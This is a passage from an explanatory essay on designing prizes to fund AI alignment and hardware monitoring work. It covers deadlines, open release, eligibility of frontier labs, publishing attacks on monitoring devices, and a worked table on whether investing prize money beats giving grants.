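A deadline frees the funder's money if nobody succeeds, but it can discourage late entrants. If the device takes three years to build, a team that hears of the prize with less than three years left will probably not try. The vaccine offer was set to expire at the end of 2020 unless manufacturers had already committed to the full supply, though Gavi and the World Bank could extend it. An automatic extension would be more predictable. For example, the funder could promise another year if any team had passed the prototype test.

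**Ownership and open release.** A winner that can patent and sell its tool may accept a smaller reward. If the funder requires the winner to publish the tool, anyone can use and improve it, but the reward has to replace the lost profit. A tool that would have earned $3 million in profit needs a prize $3 million larger. Tools with almost no customers would have earned very little, so open release adds least to the prize for the tools that most need pull funding. When the winner expects sales, a free licence for regulators and auditors is a reasonable compromise.

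Frontier laboratories, the companies building the most advanced models, have skilled staff and access that outsiders lack. But they may do the work without a prize, and a cash reward means little to them. Delaney therefore suggests limiting some alignment prizes to people outside these companies, though this could exclude an employee who has the best solution. A funder could instead let laboratories compete for recognition and reserve the money for others, but it would have to check that no laboratory secretly owned a supposedly independent team.

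Some researchers might worry that accepting money from employees of AI companies would hurt their reputations. Delaney thinks a prize with clear criteria and independent judges would reduce this concern but not eliminate it.

Publishing every attack that defeats a monitoring device can help other teams improve their designs, but it can also show an operator how to cheat. If the organisers publish nothing, however, losing teams may suspect unfair judging. The vaccine committee published its decisions without manufacturers' confidential cost information. A hardware contest could publish the scores and test procedure, share successful attacks with vetted entrants, and release the details once teams had fixed the weakness. Governments that would rely on the device should be able to inspect its design, since they would otherwise have no reason to trust it.

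### Does it pay to wait?

Delaney argues that prizes are especially attractive to AI philanthropists whose investments are growing quickly. A funder can keep prize money invested until someone wins, by which time it could have doubled or more, but has to spend grant money now. A commenter on Delaney's essay replied that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the contestant does. If both can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth no more to the contestant than £1 million today.

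We can settle this disagreement using the strong team from the earlier example, which needs $4 million now for a 60% chance of winning a prize in three years. Suppose the funder's investments return 26% a year, so they double over that time. A grant would cost the funder $4 million today. The table shows the average cost of a prize in today's money, which is the amount the funder would have to invest now to cover the expected payment.

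| Team's cost of capital | Smallest prize it would accept | Average cost to the funder in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $8.9 million | $2.7 million |
| 26% a year | $13.3 million | $4 million |
| 40% a year | $18.3 million | $5.5 million |

The commenter is therefore right that fast-growing investments give no advantage when the team's capital costs as much as the funder earns. If the team's capital costs more, as is probably true for a small start-up, a grant is cheaper. Delaney's argument holds for entrants with cheap capital, such as a large company or academics who already have salaries and equipment.

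It also leaves out risk. Investments that could double in three years could also halve, especially if they are shares in AI companies, and the funder would still owe the winner the same amount. Delaney recommends setting up a prize through a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. The safest way to reassure entrants is to hold the full prize in cash or government bonds, but that money would not earn the high returns that made waiting attractive.
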